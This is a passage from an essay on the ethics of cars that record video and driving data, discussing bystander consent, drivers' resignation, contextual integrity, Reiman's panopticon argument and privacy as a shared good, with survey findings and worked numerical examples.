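Consent can make an act acceptable that would otherwise wrong someone. A driver can agree to share recordings of their own driving, but has no authority to agree for the people the car records at a zebra crossing, just as you can't give a friend permission to read your sister's diary.

The best reply to the objection that bystanders haven't consented is that much acceptable behaviour in public happens without consent. A tourist photographing a cathedral doesn't ask everyone on the steps. If carmakers needed every bystander's agreement, any one person could block the use of a clip. Suppose a clip shows 20 people, each of whom would independently agree with a probability of 95%. All 20 would agree in only 0.95^20, or about 36%, of such clips. The company would lose nearly two-thirds of them, and even more from the busiest streets, where many pedestrians depend on cars braking in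 time. It could instead remove only the people who refuse, but then it would need to recognise them, perhaps by keeping a file of their faces.

This reply shows that universal consent is impractical, but bystanders' agreement may still matter. A company that can't ask people needs another justification, such as a duty of easy rescue, and should take more care of their interests because they had no chance to protect those interests themselves. The comparison with the tourist is also limited, because people can see the tourist's camera and step aside, and the tourist isn't collecting street scenes from 100,000 cars.

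Most people might agree to the data collection if asked, as a carmaker could argue, but they can't consent for a woman who is hiding from a violent former partner. She has a much stronger reason to refuse than most people have to agree.

#### Drivers who feel they have no choice

Even a driver's own agreement may be worth less than it seems. In *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who regularly drove what they call autonomous vehicles. Twelve drove Teslas, and Mobileye would class most of the systems they used as driver assistance.

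Only three of the 16 had specific privacy concerns about their cars. One of them, a privacy researcher, worried that passers-by didn't understand that Tesla's Sentry Mode records people who come close to a parked car. The other 13 mostly trusted the manufacturer, believed that the software needed the data to improve, or pointed out that their phones and online services already collected plenty of data. One said he had not really worried about the privacy of his car's data, and added, "Maybe I should be but I'm not."

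Perry and Ammari interpret these attitudes as digital resignation, Draper and Turow's term for wanting to control one's information but feeling unable to. Some of the interviews support this. Drivers who wanted the test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving had to allow the cabin camera, a condition one of them called "non-negotiable". The privacy researcher disliked the condition but accepted it. She was also the only participant who managed to obtain her car's data, and she was surprised that it included her speed for every second.

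Other interviews suggest that some drivers were content. One said the benefits outweighed the negatives "by far", which sounds like a judgment rather than resignation, and Perry and Ammari accept that some participants may have made an informed choice. Resigned and satisfied drivers both press "accept", so telling them apart requires offering both the same functions without data sharing. If many then switched data sharing off, their earlier agreement was probably reluctant.

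A sample of 16 is good for discovering what reasons people give. If one driver in ten held a particular view, a random sample of that size would have an 81% chance of including at least one of them. But it is very poor for estimating how common a view is. Three worried drivers out of 16 chosen at random would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 4% to 46%. This sample wasn't random, since the researchers recruited through social media and a website for research volunteers, and it left out anyone who had decided against buying such a car because of its cameras. Perry and Ammari warn that interviews may understate concern, because people name more specific worries when they hear a detailed scenario.

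Carmakers can do a lot to meet this part of the objection. A driver's agreement is meaningful if collection is off by default, drivers lose nothing by refusing, and customers can look at the clips their car has sent, but these measures don't help people outside the car.

### Privacy in public

Sceptics reply that bystanders have lost nothing, because anyone on the street could already see them. The legal scholar Cohen describes two versions of this view, that most single facts about a person are too banal to be private and that people can't claim privacy for what they have voluntarily made visible. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *United States v. Knotts* (1983), after police had followed a car using a hidden radio beeper. Reiman (1995) explains in *Driving to the Panopticon* that the court held the defendants had no privacy interest in what anyone could have seen on public roads.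 The court has since treated long records differently, holding in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of a phone's location history.

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that surveillance in public places can violate a right to privacy. Every setting, including a street, has norms about information. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness determine what people may reveal in a setting, so a patient tells a doctor about an illness but not about a salary. Norms of distribution determine where the information may go next, so the doctor may tell a specialist about the illness but may not tell the patient's employer.

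To judge a flow of information, one has to specify whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what conditions it moves. The child outside the school appears in three quite different flows:

| | A driver sees the child | BMW receives a clip | Police search stored clips for the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| About whom | The child | The child and everyone else in view | The child |
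| Sender | Nobody | BMW's software in the car | BMW |
| Recipient | The driver | BMW and possibly its partners | Police |
| Information | A glimpse that soon fades | Up to two minutes of video, with time and position | Every time and place at which the search finds the child |
| Conditions | The child can look back | The driver has agreed, but nobody asks the child | A legal demand or the company's consent |

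Franchi and colleagues would also name the company as the sender in the middle column, because it decides when to take pictures and which ones to upload. The sceptics' argument works for the driver's glance but not for the other two flows, because a glance leaves nothing to store, copy or search.

Contextual integrity can permit new flows of information. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis describes a two-step test. The analyst finds a familiar setting that resembles the new one and checks whether the new flow follows its norms. A flow that breaks them is suspect, but may still be acceptable if it serves general moral values or the purposes of the setting. One purpose of a road is to get people where they are going safely, so there is a fair argument for using the school clip to improve braking. It would be much harder to defend an employer's use of the same clip to find out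 which parents were late for work.

The result depends heavily on which familiar setting the analyst chooses. A carmaker might compare its programme to a road engineer filming a dangerous junction, while a critic might compare it to a stranger filming children at a school gate. Diamantis cites several writers who complain that the theory gives no definite answers, and predicts that in court this vagueness would favour companies, which have more money and more experience of litigation than the people suing them. That prediction remains largely untested because American privacy law still relies mostly on notice and choice. The vagueness is also a problem outside court, because the carmaker usually makes the comparison alone.

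Norms can also change to suit the technology. Once every car records the street, people will expect to be recorded, and the practice would then pass a test based only on expectations. The second step partly prevents this, since people can get used to a practice that still does them no good.

#### What people say they expect

Surveys can at least show whether recording by cars fits people's current expectations. In *Attitudes Toward Vehicle-Based Sensing and Recording*, Sleeper, Schnorf and colleagues (2015) asked 349 American drivers to imagine a car that recorded video, location and radar data for safety. They randomly assigned each person the role of the car's driver, a nearby driver or a bystander, then asked them to describe a regular situation in which the recording would help.

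Among people in the driver's role, 80% named help with their own driving as a benefit, compared with 64% of those driving nearby and 40% of bystanders. Bystanders more often named helping other drivers or catching bad ones (30%) or public safety (19%). People apparently thought of the benefits closest to them, which is one reason to be wary when drivers, or companies that sell to drivers, judge for everyone whether the benefits justify the loss of privacy.

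Sleeper and colleagues also asked people to name an everyday situation they would not want a car to record. Half named bad or illegal driving, such as texting at the wheel, and wanting to hide that is a poor argument for privacy. Others named picking up after the dog, going running, or standing in their own living room. These answers don't show how many people object to recording, because the researchers asked everyone to name a situation.

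The researchers then interviewed 15 people in the United States and Switzerland about 217 everyday activities. Participants were generally more comfortable with recording when they understood its purpose, especially if it was safety. They tended to assume that nobody was recording them near their homes, where cars are often parked or passing. Most didn't know how to recognise a car that records, and the most common guess was that it would look new or expensive. The research dates from 2014, and three of the four researchers worked at Google, which was developing self-driving cars at the time.

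*Self-Driving Cars and Data Collection* (Bloom et al., 2017) reports a survey of 302 people about networked self-driving cars. Respondents were less comfortable with secondary uses of the data, such as identifying and tracking individuals, than with uses necessary for driving.

The best figures on the general public come from *Einstellung zur Fahrzeugdatenverarbeitung* (2023), a telephone survey of 1,004 adults in Germany, conducted in August 2023 and commissioned by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. It found that 54% considered image and sound recording around cars very or rather problematic. That share fell to 26% when interviewers gave the purpose as protecting the car against theft or vandalism, 23% for helping investigators after an accident, and 19% for preventing accidents.

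Contextual integrity would predict such a drop, since the purpose affects whether a flow of data is appropriate. The 19% is weak evidence that the public approves of training, though carmakers may be tempted to quote it that way. The survey's example of preventing accidents was a car that recognises other road users early, which a car can do while discarding the images a second later. The survey had no question about clips that a company keeps for years and shares with partners, so support for those could be considerably lower.

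A large minority of the German adults surveyed, 19%, considered such recording problematic even for preventing accidents. A clip showing 20 randomly chosen German adults would include about four who hold this view. About three-quarters of respondents also wanted the driver to decide which data the manufacturer may process. Respondents weren't asked whether pedestrians should have a say.

### Power without misuse

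In "Driving to the Panopticon", Reiman wrote about plans for "intelligent" highways that would record where people drove. He worried about what such records do to people even if nobody abuses them. The title refers to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison, the Panopticon, in which a guard at the centre can see into every cell. Because the prisoners would never know when the guard was looking, they would behave as though he always was, even if nobody was in the guardhouse.

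Reiman concedes that everything a highway system records is public. But part of people's privacy comes from their public acts being scattered over many places and times, so that no single observer sees them all. Someone who gathers these records can learn who a person's friends are and perhaps whether they are faithful to their partner. Reiman therefore defines privacy as a condition in which others lack access to you, whether or not you control that access. By this definition, a town whose drivers had all freely agreed to constant tracking would still have lost its privacy.

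Without privacy, people may hide unpopular opinions for fear of losing a job or their friends. Some choices also disappear, such as driving across town without creating a record. Constant observation conveys to people that they are data for others to examine, which Reiman calls an insult even if it causes no injury. The most speculative worry is that people who grow up under observation will become childish and conventional, with little inner life from which to criticise their society.

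Reiman answers the objection that people with strong characters will do as they like whoever is watching. He argues that laws have to suit ordinary people, and that it is unjust for unconventional people to suffer for being seen. People also need some privacy to develop a strong character.

#### Do short clips fit the argument?

Reiman's argument applies to a recording system only if the system makes much of a person's life visible from one point, people know this, and the visibility matters to them, usually because somebody could act on what the system shows.

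Short clips usually reveal little about a person's life, especially if faces are covered and nothing links the clips. The woman walking to the station in the earlier example would be recorded only about 14 times in five years. Reiman would object to judging the programme alone, since each new source of records leaves people fewer ways to avoid being recorded. The Tesla drivers who said that their phones already collected more had a point, but people going to a demonstration can leave their phones at home, and they can't easily hide their faces from a car's cameras.

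Most bystanders don't know about the clips, so the clips can't yet be making them cautious. Putting signs on cars would respect people's right to know, but a sign that says only that a car can record would put pedestrians in the position of Bentham's prisoners, who know that somebody may be watching but not when. Secrecy would be a bad solution because bystanders couldn't object, and Reiman thinks that invading someone's privacy is an insult even if the person never finds out. A better sign would also list limits on what the car can do, for example that it must cover faces before anything leaves the car.

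The comparison with Bentham's prison is imperfect because the guard there can punish people, while BMW has no interest in whether a pedestrian is unfaithful or goes to a demonstration. The comparison is more accurate when the police, an employer or an insurer can get the recordings. It fits GM's sales of driving data better than BMW's clips, because GM's records covered people's ordinary driving and could affect their insurance.

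Tesla drivers often needed a high "Safety Score", which depended on how hard they braked and turned, to get the test version of Full Self-Driving. Perry and Ammari found that drivers changed how they drove to keep their scores up. That supports Reiman's claim that observation changes behaviour, though these drivers knew the exact reward, and gentler driving is hardly a serious loss of freedom. Such scoring would be more worrying if it rewarded people for avoiding certain neighbourhoods.

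Reiman offers arguments and examples rather than measurements. His most speculative prediction was a childish society, and thirty years of far more detailed records have not obviously produced one. There is better evidence for more limited effects. Perry and Ammari cite research by Rosso and colleagues, who found changes in people's internet searches after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of government surveillance in 2013.

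Carmakers' best reply is to make sure that their systems never gather the details of people's lives in one place. Reiman distinguishes formal protections, which are rules such as a ban on opening letters, from material protections, which are physical obstacles such as locks or distance. He trusts material protections more because powerful people can ignore rules. Masking faces in the car is a material protection. In September, BMW made a change that lets cars upload unmasked faces, so the people filmed now have to rely on a promise instead.

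### Privacy as a shared good

Arguments based on consent and contextual integrity usually start from one person's information, but one person's decision to share data can expose others. Even when people choose freely and are well informed, their choices may produce more disclosure than anyone wants. *Privacy as a Public Good* (Fairfield and Engel, 2015) compares this to pollution, where each person gets the benefit of an action while part of the harm falls on everyone else.

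Suppose 100 car owners live in one neighbourhood, where they also walk. Each one who joins a data programme gets improvements worth €10 to them and gives up privacy that they value at €4. Their car also films the other 99 people, at a cost in privacy of €0.10 to each. Joining gains each owner €6, whatever the others do, so they all join. Each then also bears the cost of 99 other cars:

10 − 4 − 99 × 0.10 = −3.90.

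Everyone is €3.90 worse off than if nobody had joined. An owner who leaves alone increases their loss to €9.90, because they give up the €6 and still appear in everyone else's recordings.

The strongest reply is that safety is a shared good too. If each participating car also makes the other 99 people safer, that benefit offsets the lost privacy. In this example, everyone gains from the programme once each participating car gives each of them more than about four cents' worth of extra safety. If the extra safety were worth more than the lost privacy, people deciding for themselves might even share too little. A high rate of participation therefore can't prove that carmakers collect the right amount of data, but the argument doesn't show that they collect too much either. Someone has to estimate the effects on people who aren't customers.

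If masking reduced the cost to each bystander from ten cents to two, each owner would be €4.02 better off with everyone in the programme, even without any extra safety.

#### Why people may sell their privacy cheaply

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu et al., 2022) uses a mathematical model of online platforms to study a related problem. If other people's data already reveal a good deal about you, you have less reason to protect your own. You would therefore accept a lower price for them, and people share too much.

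Suppose a car owner values her privacy at €4, but her neighbours' recordings already reveal nine-tenths of what hers would. Refusing to share her data would then protect only €0.40 of that value, so a €0.50 discount is enough to persuade her. The company could then claim that she hardly cares about privacy, although she would have given up €4 to keep all of it. Some of the drivers Perry and Ammari interviewed may have been in this position when they said their information was already out there. Their indifference could be rational and still be poor evidence of what they would choose if everyone's data were better protected.

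The model fits continuous location records better than short clips. One neighbour's emergency stop reveals very little about where another neighbour drives, so most drivers in BMW's programme could still protect themselves by refusing to take part. The model fits bystanders better than drivers, because bystanders appear in other people's recordings whatever they do.

#### Groups that nobody represents

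Some information, such as the map of New York's food vendors, describes a whole group, and no member can hide it alone. Franchi and colleagues cite Mantelero's argument that privacy should therefore count partly as a collective right.

It is harder to say who should exercise such a right. Street vendors or delivery workers may have an association that could negotiate limits on how companies use images of them, but people who happen to be waiting at the same crossing have no such group. An elected city council could represent them, for example by banning the collection of clips near clinics or places of worship. But the council may also run the inspectors who want to find unlicensed vendors, which would give it a conflict of interest. A majority of residents might support the council in this, since the map would not harm them.

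Fairfield and Engel are more hopeful about cooperation than the example of the 100 car owners suggests. They cite experiments in which people contribute to shared goods more often than simple economic theory predicts, particularly when they can talk to each other and penalise those who don't contribute. Neighbours could agree to turn off collection on their own street, but this is much harder on a main road, where most cars belong to people from elsewhere.

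### What a perfectly secure system would leave

Even if a carmaker built a system in which no clip ever leaked, no employee opened one without permission, and the software hid every face and number plate, critics could still object to collecting the data. The table separates these remaining objections from the problems that good design could solve.

| Objection | What design can do | What would remain |
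|---|---|---|
| Drivers agree because they feel they have no choice | Keep all functions available to those who refuse | Very little |
| Bystanders never agreed | Reduce what each clip reveals and how long it lasts | Nobody asked them |
| Recording breaks the norms of the street | Prevent searches for individuals and uses unrelated to safety | Some people object to any stored recording |
| Records of movement give power to those who hold them | Keep clips few, short and unlinked | The company still decides what to record |
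| Individual choices expose other people | Lower the cost to each bystander | Authorised users can still draw conclusions about groups |

Security protects people only from those whom the system's owner wants to keep out. If the owner authorises the police or a marketing department to search the data for demonstrators, they can do so even if the system is perfectly secure. Better encryption therefore can't settle many of the remaining objections, which are about who has the authority to decide how the data is used.

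The complaint that nobody asked permission is weaker when a clip reveals almost nothing, but it still applies. If a stranger on a train photographed you asleep, kept the picture in a locked drawer for a month and then burned it, you would suffer no practical harm, but you might still feel that the stranger should have left you alone. You would probably mind less if the picture helped to prevent crashes, and even less if the stranger had needed permission from an official you could vote out of office.
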